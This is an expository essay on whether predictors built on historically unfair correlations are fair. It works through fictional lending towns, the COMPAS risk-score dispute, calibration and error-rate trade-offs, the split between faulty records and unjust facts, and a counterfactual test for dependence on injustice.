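# Correcting predictions that rest on historically unfair correlations

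## How a predictor learns from the past

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers often have to make decisions that depend on future events, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will commit another crime. Many of them use a predictor, a rule that estimates a future outcome from facts about a person or place. Usually a computer derives the rule from records of past cases. Some patterns in those records exist only because somebody once treated people unjustly. For instance, where lenders refused mortgages to a whole district for decades, families there had less chance to build wealth, and people without wealth default more easily. The district's postcode then correctly predicts default. This is a historically unfair correlation, a real statistical link that exists because of past injustice. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether decision-makers may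 use such correlations, and about whether the remedy is to change the predictor, change the decisions based on it, or compensate people in some other way.

### From old files to a decision

Consider a lender in a fictional town with two districts, Northside and Southside. For decades the town's lenders refused mortgages in Southside because an ethnic minority lived there. Northside families bought houses and saved, while Southside families rented. The refusals have since stopped, and the lender now has files on 200 past loans, 100 from each district. (Default is far more common in these files than any real lender would tolerate, which keeps the arithmetic small.)

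Each file contains features, which are facts the lender knew when it made the loan, such as income, savings and postcode. It also contains a recorded outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted. The target is whether a new applicant will default, which is what the lender wants to know. For loans, the recorded outcome matches the target fairly well. The match is worse for courts, which want to know about crimes but mostly have records of arrests.

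*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes training as fitting many versions of a rule to past cases and selecting the one with the smallest prediction error, the gap between the rule's estimates and what happened. Suppose the version selected for the lender uses a single feature, whether a borrower's savings would cover three months of payments. Past borrowers with such savings defaulted 10 percent of the time, and those without defaulted 60 percent of the time. Income and postcode do not improve the predictions once the rule includes savings. A new applicant without such savings therefore gets a score of 60 percent.

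The search for a rule doesn't test why savings go with repayment. Thrift would produce the pattern, and so would an old refusal to lend in half the town, but in both cases the rule that uses savings has the smaller error. The score is strictly a fact about people who share the applicant's features, not about the applicant. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) models people with identical features as indistinguishable to the procedure, so the best available estimate for any of them is the share of them who have the outcome. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls the step from such a pattern to one person's future a "leap of faith" that institutions have been taking for centuries.

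A lender that predicts a 60 percent chance of default still has to decide what to do. It could refuse anyone above a threshold, say 50 percent, or it could ask for a guarantor or offer a smaller loan. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the threshold as a normative choice, because a lower one catches more defaulters but also turns away more people who would have repaid. In court, a judge decides the outcome and may ignore the score. The distinction between prediction and decision matters for assigning blame. Hedden points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that people can put a perfectly fair predictor to nefarious use.

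### Why deleting the group does not delete it

A protected group is a group, such as a race or a sex, against which the law restricts discrimination. In the town it is the ethnic minority, which makes up 90 of the 100 Southside borrowers and 10 of the 100 Northside ones. Deleting ethnicity from the files before training, an obvious precaution, changes nothing here because the rule uses only savings. In Southside, 40 borrowers in 100 have three months' savings, compared with 80 in 100 in Northside. If minority and majority borrowers within a district save alike, the average score is 38 percent for the minority and 22 percent for the majority, even when the data doesn't include ethnicity.

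Suppose the lender then deletes savings too. The search falls back on postcode and gives every Southside applicant 40 percent and every Northside applicant 20 percent. The two group averages stay at 38 and 22 percent, but individual scores become less precise. A Southside applicant with good savings now gets a score of 40 percent instead of 10.

Postcode in this second rule is a proxy, a feature that predicts partly because it stands in for something else. It stands in for savings, but it also indicates ethnicity. Someone guessing a borrower's ethnicity from the postcode alone would be right nine times in ten. Adding features improves these guesses. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which no two people from different groups share the same combination of features. The features then identify the group perfectly, so leaving out the group variable doesn't remove that information.

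According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, risk assessment tools in criminal justice leave out race but typically include age, and black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. ZIP codes also correlate with ethnicity.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over such a tool began in May 2016, when the US news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation into COMPAS. This commercial software, from a company then named Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and crime among friends and family, but not race.

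A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for a new arrest within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk and compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people without the outcome whom the predictor flags. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score.

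Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias, arguing that a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for everyone. ProPublica agreed that about 60 percent of the people with that label, whether black or white, were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), three researchers outside the company, reanalysed the data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and agreed with Northpointe. They were in effect testing for calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, in every group, about 20 percent of the people with a score of 20 percent have the outcome, and likewise for other scores.

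| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score among people with no new arrest (ProPublica) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among people with a new arrest (ProPublica) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among people in the low category (Flores and colleagues) | 35% | 29% |
| New arrest among people in the medium category (Flores and colleagues) | 56% | 53% |
| New arrest among people in the high category (Flores and colleagues) | 75% | 73% |

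Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had applied the scale to people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had built it for people on probation or parole. They complained too that ProPublica had combined the medium and high categories. This second objection is weaker than it seems. When Flores and colleagues counted only the high category as a positive prediction, the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose from about two to one to nearly three to one.

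Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law review article on race and risk assessment, concludes that both sides were right and were stressing different measures of equality. This left unexplained how a tool could do so well on one measure and so badly on the other.

### Why a calibrated score makes unequal errors

The explanation lies in the base rate, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. In the Broward data 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports. In the town, 40 percent of Southside borrowers and 20 percent of Northside borrowers default. If 100 new applicants from each district resemble the old borrowers, and the lender flags everyone with a score of 60 percent, the counts look like this:

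| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60%: would default / would repay | 12 / 8 | 36 / 24 |
| Score of 10%: would default / would repay | 8 / 72 | 4 / 36 |
| Base rate of default | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80, or 10% | 24 of 60, or 40% |
| False negative rate | 8 of 20, or 40% | 4 of 40, or 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated. Among people with a score of 60 percent, 60 percent default in both districts, and among people with a score of 10 percent, 10 percent do. Yet a Southside applicant who would have repaid is four times as likely to get a refusal as a Northside applicant who would have repaid. Southside simply has more people in the high-score pile, and two-fifths of that pile are always mistakes. It also has fewer repayers to spread the mistakes over. (Counted by ethnicity and not by district, the false positive rates are about 36 percent for the minority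 and 12 percent for the majority.)

Chouldechova puts the relation into one equation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who have the outcome, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the predictor misses. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Southside this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.4, and for Northside 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

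Going easier on Southside would lower the false positive rate there but raise the false negative rate. To bring the false positive rate down to 10 percent, the lender would have to approve 18 of the 24 good borrowers it now refuses. Because all 60 people in the pile look the same in the files, it would have to approve 45 of them at random to reach those 18, and the other 27 would default. The false negative rate would rise from 10 percent to about 78 percent. Chouldechova finds something similar in the Broward data, where matching the white false positive rate, with PPV held at the white level, would mean missing around 70 percent of the black defendants who reoffend.

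Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version for scores. Scores can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not, only if the predictor is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting these three conditions approximately requires something close to one of those two cases. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it covers a loan officer's hunches as well as software.

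The mathematics does not determine which measure to give up. Hedden argues that none of the usual statistical criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness, because an obviously fair and optimal predictor can violate all the others even when base rates are equal. For example, suppose two more districts each have a base rate of 35 percent. In one, half the applicants have a 10 percent risk and half have a 60 percent risk; in the other, everyone has a 35 percent risk. A lender who knows these risks exactly and refuses anyone above 50 percent will have a false positive rate of about 31 percent in the first district and zero in the second, yet it is hard to identify anyone the predictor has treated unfairly.

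A gap in false positive rates does seem to be weak evidence of a defect in the predictor. But calibration alone guarantees little. The crude postcode rule is calibrated too, and with a threshold of 30 percent it would reject everyone from Southside, including the 40 applicants in 100 with good savings. A gap in error rates can also matter because it affects who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Chouldechova shows that where a high score brings a harsher penalty, people in the group with the higher base rate will on average get harsher penalties even if they never reoffend. If a high score brings help instead, that group gets extra help.

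Ten years after the dispute began, risk assessment has changed less than one might expect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most tools in use still rely on older statistical formulas rather than machine learning. Validation studies mostly check whether predictions are equally accurate across groups, which was Northpointe's test, and less often compare error rates. They also report on the first randomised field trial of such a tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which courts use before trial. Judges followed its recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. This suggests that the fairness of a score may be only weakly related to the fairness of what happens to defendants, though one trial of one tool cannot show that scores never matter in court.

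The dispute hardly touched the base rates themselves. Flores and colleagues wrote that racial differences in rearrest "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". This is defensible as a statement about the test. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror, since an accurate forecast reflects the inequality of the past, and distorting the forecast does not remove that inequality. Sometimes the records exaggerate the inequality, as when police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. In the town, however, the records are correct. Southside borrowers default twice as often because fewer of them have savings, and fewer have savings because lenders turned their parents away. Had lenders treated the two districts alike, 80 in 100 Southside applicants might have savings today. The base rates would then be equal, and so would the error rates.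 This leaves open whether an accurate prediction is fair when the base rates come from past injustice.

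## Faulty records and unjust facts

Past injustice can make records wrong. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, calls this accuracy-affecting injustice. Past injustice can also leave people with lower wages, worse health or fewer skills, and records may describe these disadvantages correctly. Hellman calls this nonaccuracy-affecting injustice. Plainer names for the two are faulty records and unjust facts.

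Suppose an employer trains a predictor of job success on managers' performance reviews, and the managers rate women lower than men who do equally good work. The reviews then understate how good the women are as employees. Similarly, when police watch one group more closely than another, arrest records overstate how much the groups differ in crime. Hellman would also include a face-recognition system that does badly on black faces because its developers collected too few images of them, provided that injustice explains the shortage. Honest mistakes don't count, and even a fair-minded employer will make some because being a good employee is hard to measure.

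Accurate records can reflect unjust facts. If employers discriminate against black workers, more of those workers end up in low-wage jobs, and a file that shows their low wages is correct. If politicians underfund schools in poor neighbourhoods, pupils leave with fewer skills, and a good test will show it. Hellman observed in 2020 that people who call data biased usually mean that the records are faulty, and expected those faults to diminish as data collection improved. The unjust facts would remain, and Hellman argues that acting on them can add to the original wrong.

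### Splitting a gap in two

A larger town with rounder figures lets us measure each part. The town has two districts, North and South, and two groups of 1,000 borrowers each, A and B. It once barred members of B from living in North. The ban has ended, but 80 percent of A and only 20 percent of B live there today. In both groups, 10 percent of borrowers in North default, as do 20 percent of those in South. The only useful thing the lender knows about each borrower is their district.

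| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in North / South | 800 / 200 | 200 / 800 |
| Real defaults in North / South | 80 / 40 | 20 / 160 |
| Real default rate | 12% | 18% |
| Defaults in the faulty records, North / South | 80 / 40 | 20 / 200 |
| Default rate in the faulty records | 12% | 22% |

If the lender's records are correct, a predictor that uses district gives everyone in North a score of 10 percent and everyone in South 20 percent. It is calibrated in both groups, since a score of 20 percent means a 20 percent chance of default for both A and B. The average score is still 12 percent for A and 18 percent for B. This 6-point gap comes entirely from where people live. If 80 percent of B lived in North, B's default rate would also be 12 percent. The link between group and district is therefore a historically unfair correlation, and the lender's records describe it accurately.

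Now suppose the lender's staff were stricter with members of B in South. When a borrower there missed a payment, staff gave members of A time to catch up, but marked some loans to members of B as defaults straight away. As a result, 40 loans that members of B went on to repay appear in the files as defaults. B's recorded default rate is 25 percent instead of 20 in South, and 22 percent instead of 18 overall. The gap between the groups is now 10 points, of which 6 come from unjust facts and 4 from faulty records.

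A predictor that uses only district and is trained on these files gives everyone in South a score of 24 percent, because the files show 240 defaults among 1,000 borrowers there. That includes the 200 members of A, whose own records are correct. For B's borrowers in South, the score is 4 points too harsh, but checking it against the same files makes it look slightly lenient, because they show that 25 percent of those borrowers defaulted. Across the whole town, the error adds 3.2 points to B's average score and 0.8 to A's.

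This is an example of model bias, which is group-related error that comes from the records, the choice of target or the training of the predictor. Developers can produce it even with accurate records if they predict the wrong thing, as when a US health-care algorithm used patients' past costs in place of their illness. The 6-point gap is different, because a predictor can reproduce it without making any error about either group.

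### What better data can repair

The lender could pull the 200 files that list a member of B in South as a defaulter, compare them with the actual payments, and correct the 40 false entries. The gap would fall from 10 points to 6. More checking would not reduce it further, because the other 180 members of B listed as defaulters did default. To bring B's recorded rate down to A's 12 percent, the lender would have to enter 60 real defaults as repayments, which would create new faulty records.

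More informative data would not close the gap either. Asking about savings might let the lender tell reliable borrowers in South from unreliable ones. That would help many people, because someone in South with good savings would no longer get a score of 20 percent. But a predictor calibrated within a group must give that group an average score equal to its base rate, so the averages would stay at 12 and 18 percent however many features the lender added.

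Collecting more of the same data helps least. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector often misses women's smiles. The engineer adds more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same remedy, without success, on a predictor that rates female job candidates lower than male ones. The detector had been trained on too few pictures of women, but the job predictor had been trained on skewed human ratings, and the new files contained more of the same. In the town, another 10,000 loans handled by the same staff would only make the lender more confident in the 25 percent figure.

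A gap in error rates doesn't show which kind of injustice is involved. *Past injustice and future harm*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Hellman, gives ProPublica's finding about COMPAS as an example of accuracy-affecting injustice, because black defendants were more likely to be mistakenly labeled high-risk. But the lender in the first town wrongly refused Southside's good borrowers four times as often as Northside's, even though every record there was correct. COMPAS may well have learned from faulty records, since it relies on arrests, but ProPublica's comparison of error rates can't show that by itself.

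### Other ways of dividing bias

Several other writers divide bias into categories much like Hellman's, but they draw the boundaries differently, which causes confusion when people use the terms interchangeably.

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by where it comes from. Preexisting bias exists in society before anyone builds the system, technical bias comes from the technology itself, and emergent bias appears once people are using it. Preexisting bias covers both of Hellman's kinds. The housing ban and the strict staff came before the predictor, so all 10 points of the town's gap are preexisting. Friedman and Nissenbaum also make unfairness part of the definition of bias, so a systematic error without an unfair outcome doesn't count. On this view a perfectly accurate predictor could still be biased, though statisticians don't normally use the word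 that way.

Suresh and Guttag identify five sources of harm, sorted by stage of development. Measurement bias and historical bias are the two most relevant here. Measurement bias arises when the recorded outcome or a feature is a poor stand-in for what the developers care about, and is poorer for some groups than for others. In one of their examples, doctors more often miss conditions in women when the main symptom is pain that the patient reports, so "diagnosed with the condition" is a worse measure of illness for women than for men. Historical bias can arise "even if the data is perfectly measured and sampled". For instance, a flawless record of crime might still reflect whatever has led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

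Historical bias resembles Hellman's unjust facts but is a wider category. Suresh and Guttag require only that the world as it is leads to outcomes that people don't want, while Hellman requires that somebody was wronged. Suresh and Guttag's example is an image search for "CEO" at a time when women ran 5 percent of the largest US companies. Someone with no view about why that figure was so low could still reasonably ask whether the search results should match it.

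Mayson starts with a racial gap in crime data and asks what could have produced it. One possibility is distortion, such as skewed policing, thin data on one group or deliberate tampering. The other is a real difference in how often the groups commit the crime. Mayson traces such differences to social conditions, and says that crimes of poverty vary by race where society has segregated communities of color and deprived them of resources. In Hellman's terms, those are unjust facts. But a real difference need not result from injustice. Mayson cites research in which white and Hispanic college students used illegal drugs more than black and Asian students did, and oppression of white students would not plausibly explain that difference.

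| Case | Hellman | Suresh and Guttag | Mayson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers underrate women who do equally good work | Accuracy-affecting | Measurement bias | Distortion |
| The training pictures include few black faces | Accuracy-affecting, if injustice is the reason | Representation bias (too few examples) | Distortion |
| One group defaults more because employers discriminated against it | Nonaccuracy-affecting | Historical bias | Real difference |
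| One group defaults more for reasons that involve no injustice | Neither | Historical bias, if the result is unwanted | Real difference |

All three divisions separate the first row from the third. This distinction matters most in practice because better records can help in the first case but not in the third. The fourth row matters because a lender who has cleaned up its files and still finds a gap knows that the gap is real, but not yet that it is unjust. Showing that it is unjust takes historical evidence, such as a record of a housing ban. Hellman accepts that decision-makers will rarely have proof that injustice caused a correlation, and thinks a well-supported belief is enough to count as a reason. The less likely the belief is to be true, the weaker the reason. Public policy may require more certainty.

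### Can anyone measure the two parts in COMPAS?

The 6 and 4 split in the town is stipulated, but Mayson says the size of the distortion is hardly ever known in real cases. Developers use arrests because they cannot observe crimes directly, so they have nothing to compare the arrests with.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) may seem to get around this. It analyses the data that ProPublica collected on COMPAS, and attributes 79.42 percent of the racial bias in a model's output to the dataset and 20.58 percent to the model itself.

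Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first use three techniques to test whether race affects the scores of people who are otherwise similar. Weighting counts some people more heavily until the black and non-black groups look alike in, say, age. Matching keeps pairs of similar people and discards the rest. A causal forest, a machine-learning method, repeatedly splits the data into small sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that black people get scores 12 to 19 percent higher than similar people who are not black, depending on the technique.

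COMPAS is a trade secret, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai train a stand-in on the data using logistic regression, a standard formula for turning features into a probability. Black people are 2.07 times as likely as others to be labeled high-risk in the dataset, and 2.66 times as likely in the new model's predictions. The researchers express these figures as ratios of 0.4821 and 0.3755, where 1 would mean equal shares, and measure bias as the distance from 1. By that measure, bias grows from 0.5179 to 0.6245, an increase of 20.58 percent.

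The arithmetic here contains a mistake, because 20.58 percent is how much the gap grew, not the model's share of the final gap. That share is 0.1066 divided by 0.6245, or about 17 percent, which leaves 83 percent for the dataset. The split also depends heavily on the measure used. Measured by how far 2.07 and 2.66 exceed 1, the dataset's share is only about 65 percent.

A larger problem is that, according to the appendix, the outcome in the dataset is the COMPAS score from 1 to 10, not a new arrest or a crime. The stand-in model therefore learned to imitate COMPAS. The 79 percent attributed to the dataset already includes whatever COMPAS did to the records it was built on, and the other 21 percent is what the stand-in model added by copying COMPAS.

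Even that addition may involve no new unfairness in the usual sense. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that a model trained for accuracy picks up traits that go with being black and treats them as signs of risk, but reducing a probability to a yes-or-no label can widen a gap even when the data are correct. In the town with correct records, B defaults 1.5 times as often as A. A lender that refuses everyone with a risk above 15 percent refuses 80 percent of B and 20 percent of A, which is four times the rate. This method would attribute most of that gap to the model, even though the predictor is calibrated and no record is wrong.

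The estimate of 12 to 19 percent doesn't isolate the effect of faulty records either. COMPAS does not use race, so two people whose answers and records match on every factor it uses should get the same score. If a gap remains between "similar" people, the comparison must have left out something that affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but their table of variables lists neither prior offences nor income. The gap could therefore reflect real differences in employment, extra arrests for the same conduct, or both.

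Adding prior arrests to the comparison would not settle the matter, because two men with the same number of arrests could have behaved quite differently. Mayson, who once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three past arrests were weak evidence about a black man's conduct there, since police arrested black men all the time for trivial things. For a white man, three arrests were a sign of serious trouble.

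So the study cannot separate faulty records from unjust facts, and its categories would make that difficult even with better data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the dataset's share "social bias", a term they use for both racial disparities in policing and economic inequality. In the town, the same method would give the same answer for a recorded gap of 10 points whether the true split between faulty records and unjust facts was 6 and 4, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10.

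The difference matters for their main argument, which is that making a predictor fairer need not make it less accurate about crime. If the gap comes from faulty records, lowering the scores of the group with the inflated records makes those scores more accurate. In the town, that would mean cutting B's recorded rate in South from 25 percent to 20. Cutting it below 20 percent would make the predictor less accurate about who defaults. Whether fairness reduces accuracy therefore depends on a number that is not in the study.

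To find that number, researchers need evidence of what people did that does not come from the police. For drug offences, they can use surveys that ask people about their own drug use. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that black people make up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 percent of drug arrests. People can lie in surveys, but a difference this large is good evidence that drug arrests are a faulty record of drug crime.

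Violent crime is a harder case. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests exaggerate racial differences there too, and note that their own estimate of 12 to 19 percent is close to the 11 percent racial gap that other researchers found in pretrial detention. They concede that the comparison is not conclusive, and it seems weak, since two different quantities can be similar in size for unrelated reasons. Mayson reports the opposite view from Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who hold that arrests for violent offences are a sound measure and that the difference in offending is real. She does not take a side. Even records for a category as narrow as violent crime may have hidden faults. For example, if white communities report domestic violence less often, arrests will understate how much of it happens there.

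## When a correlation is not intrinsic to the prediction

After the lender in the larger town has corrected its files, the district still predicts default, with rates of 10 percent in North and 20 percent in South. A borrower from South might object that an address has nothing to do with repaying a loan. People who call a correlation "not intrinsic" to a prediction can mean that the feature doesn't cause the outcome, that the link would vanish without some injustice, or that the feature is morally irrelevant to the decision. These objections often appear together, but any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

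### Cause, injustice and relevance

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, discuss Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz's example of an insurance algorithm that charges more to people who have visited a free website about a genetic mutation. People visit the site because they carry the mutation, which leads to expensive claims. The visits don't cause the claims, but the correlation between them doesn't depend on injustice either, since people in a perfectly just society would also look up their own conditions.

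It would be a mistake to accept only evidence that causes what we infer from it. A fingerprint on a window doesn't cause a burglary, but courts rightly use it. Insurers go to the other extreme. Under their standard of actuarial fairness, premiums should match expected losses. Kassam and Marino note that a predictive correlation is enough under this standard, even if nobody understands it.

Unstable housing makes treatment less effective, because patients without a settled home miss follow-up appointments and have trouble storing medicines. This effect might be far smaller if they had decent transport and support, so a causal link can still depend on injustice.

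A death in the family can also cause financial trouble, and would do so in any society. Many US states still limit how far car insurers may count such an event against a customer. The moral objection is that people shouldn't pay more because of a misfortune they could not control, however well it predicts their claims.

Which differences between people are morally relevant depends on the decision, and loan data cannot settle which ones are. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) take up Aristotle's point that a court setting the penalty for a killing should ignore whether the killer or the victim was rich. They add that a government setting tax rates usually should consider income. In their view, a society has to stipulate which differences matter for which purpose.

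People seem to care about causes and moral relevance even when they know that data is predictive. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) reports a 2019 survey of 1,095 US adults, who read that a car insurer and a lender had found various kinds of personal data to be predictive. Three-quarters thought it fair for the insurer to use speeding tickets, but only a third thought it fair for the lender. For credit reports, 68 percent thought it fair for the lender to use them and 36 percent for the insurer. Respondents who called a practice fair mostly explained why the link made sense to them. Those who called it unfair mostly complained that the data lumped together morally different people, as when one wrote of night driving, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

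Kiviat had found much the same among policymakers in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), a study of the dispute over credit scores in car insurance. The policymakers wanted an acceptable causal explanation and assurance that the scores did not treat irresponsible and unlucky people alike. We learn little from either study about dependence on injustice. The survey scenarios left out who would lose from the use of the data, and we can't expect most people to raise the history of mortgage lending unprompted.

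### A test for dependence on injustice

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) set out an early version of the idea. They imagine an accurate mortgage algorithm and a couple who live in a district that was once redlined, meaning that organisations had marked it, for racist reasons, as a place where people should not get mortgages. The schools lack money and a polluting highway runs nearby. Injustice has affected both where the couple live and how likely they are to repay, so it is a hidden common cause of their postcode and their risk of default. The postcode predicts default as long as conditions stay the same, but would stop doing so if the injustice eased.

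Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach focused mainly on how the algorithm compares people. It treats the couple exactly like an applicant who is just as risky but has suffered no such disadvantage. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi focused instead on the evidence itself. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), they relied on a distinction between predictive evidence, such as a defendant's background, and diagnostic evidence, such as a trace the crime left. By October 2025 they had come to think this distinction too crude, and proposed the Counterfactual Independence Principle.

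According to the principle, anyone who acts on a piece of evidence should consider whether it would still predict the outcome in a nearby world without the relevant injustices, as well as whether it does so in this one. Evidence that would still predict has counterfactual independence. Using evidence without it to impose burdens on people is morally worse, though the principle stops short of an outright ban and treats uses that help people differently. The test has four steps:

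1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, meaning rules and practices that systematically put some groups at a disadvantage.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the mechanism, and consider whether the evidence would still support the prediction.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

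In symbols, E is the evidence, O is the outcome, P is probability in the actual world, and P* is probability in the world without the unjust mechanism. The evidence predicts the outcome if P(O | E) is greater than P(O | not E), and it passes the test if P*(O | E) is also greater than P*(O | not E). For the lender, the actual figures are 20 percent in South and 10 percent in North. Whether the evidence passes the test depends on the P* figures, which nobody can look up.

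The three philosophers' main example compares two systems that a police force might use to decide where to send officers. One predicts crime from past crime data, and the other uses cameras to record offences as they happen. Suppose the cameras cover the city evenly. Both systems may send officers to the same minority neighbourhood, and in both cases old discrimination helps explain why it has more crime.

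In the past data, location predicts crime because redlining and segregation led to disinvestment, underfunded schools, scarce jobs and concentrated poverty. The three argue that without redlining and segregation, location would probably no longer predict crime. The data therefore fail the test. The camera, by contrast, directly records where someone commits an offence. In a just world there would be fewer offences in the neighbourhood, but footage of one would still be good evidence that it had happened there.

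The three philosophers accept that injustice can influence where cameras go, and reply that it doesn't influence how a lens works. That is true of any single recording, but even coverage matters too. If the police put most of the cameras in minority neighbourhoods, the number of recordings from each place would be poor evidence of where crime was most common. That would be the same kind of faulty record that the lender has already removed from its files.

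Past crime data can pass the test too. A busy railway station attracts theft because crowds are distracting and make thieves hard to pick out, and none of that depends on injustice. Nor does the inference that burglars may come back to a block after a run of break-ins over several nights. So the test applies to a particular correlation, not to a whole dataset. A predictor trained on a city's crime records will pick up both the station and the disinvested neighbourhood, and its score for a place won't show which kind of mechanism produced that score.

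Suppose a hospital has a scarce drug and wants to give it to the patients who will benefit most. Type 2 diabetes makes the drug less effective, and diabetes is more common in some communities because they have worse access to good food and preventive care. The three philosophers hold that the correlation between diabetes and poor results is intrinsic to the prediction, because in a just world fewer people in those communities would have diabetes, but the drug would work just as badly in those who did. Low income and unstable housing also predict poor results, but only because they make it harder for patients to attend appointments or store the drug. With equal access, these features would no longer predict poor results, so their correlation is not intrinsic.

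This verdict depends on exactly what we imagine away. A drug that needs a fridge will spoil without one even in a just world. If we imagine away only the unfair evictions of patients, somebody who has lost a home in a fire will still have nowhere to keep the drug, and unstable housing will still predict a poor result. To reach the three philosophers' answer, we have to imagine away the lack of help for people in that position and regard that lack as an injustice. That may well be right, but it is a moral judgment about what a health service owes its patients, and people who reject it can apply the same test and get the opposite answer.

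The three philosophers suspect that prior convictions predict new crimes largely because former offenders remain under pressures that injustice created, and because discriminatory policing affects who has a record. They have the same doubts about tools such as COMPAS, and would rather rely on the seriousness of the current offence or a stated intention to flee. They suggest that the correlation between past convictions and future crime could well disappear without racial discrimination. It seems more likely to shrink, since some people would presumably offend repeatedly in any society.

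### Floods or refused mortgages

The larger town can illustrate two different explanations of the same 6-point gap between A and B. The gap comes from multiplying two differences:

gap = (share of B in South − share of A in South) × (default rate in South − default rate in North)

= (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.06, or 6 points

Group is linked to district because the groups live in different places, and district is linked to default because default rates differ between districts.

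Suppose South lies beside a river. Floods close its workplaces most winters, so people lose wages and some miss payments. The river would still flood if no lender had ever wronged anyone in South, so living there would still predict default. The correlation passes the test, provided the flooding really is bad luck. If the council had built flood walls for North and refused them to South, the mechanism would itself be unjust.

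Suppose instead that there are no floods, but banks refused mortgages in South for decades. Households there rented, so they built no equity, which is a home's value minus the debt owed on it. An owner in North who loses a job can sell the house or borrow against it, but a tenant in South who loses a job has no house to use this way, and defaults. Suppose also that if banks had lent equally in both districts, South's default rate would be 10 percent too. The district then wouldn't help predict default, so it fails the test.

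Neither story explains how so many members of B came to live in South. The town may have barred them from North, as in the original example, or their ancestors may have been fishing families who settled by the river because they liked it there.

| | Floods cause the extra defaults | Refused mortgages cause the extra defaults |
|---|---|---|
| The town barred B from North | District passes; only the link from group to district is unjust | District fails; both links are unjust |
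| B settled in South freely | District passes; neither link is unjust | District fails; only the link from district to default is unjust |

If South floods and the town barred B from North, the lender's score rests on a fact about a river. Yet because of the ban, members of B get the higher score four times as often as members of A. The test gives no reason to object to this, just as it gives none when a hospital takes account of diabetes. But passing the test rules out only one particular complaint. Whether the lender wrongs B is a separate question, which Hellman would still raise because she argues that acting on accurate data can add to an earlier wrong.

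If B settled freely and the banks refused to lend in South, the banks wronged a district rather than a group. The 200 members of A who live there have the same complaint as the 800 members of B. A lender that looked only for differences between A and B could easily overlook those 200 members of A.

Undoing either injustice would close the gap between the groups, because the gap is the product of two factors and either change would make one of them zero. Borrowers' scores would depend on which injustice was undone. If the ban had never existed and B lived where A does, both groups would default at 12 percent, but everyone in South would still get a score of 20. If the banks had lent in South, every borrower in town would get a score of 10.

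Mistaking one explanation for the other can also cost the lender money. *Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning the range of circumstances to which it can properly be extended. Someone can know an accurate statistic and still be wrong about when it applies. Suppose a charity gives every household in South enough savings to cover a lost job. A lender that thinks of South as simply a risky place will keep turning away people who have become safe borrowers. In the flood version, the savings might also help, but the river would still interrupt work every winter, so some of the extra risk would probably remain.

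### Who can know what a just world looks like?

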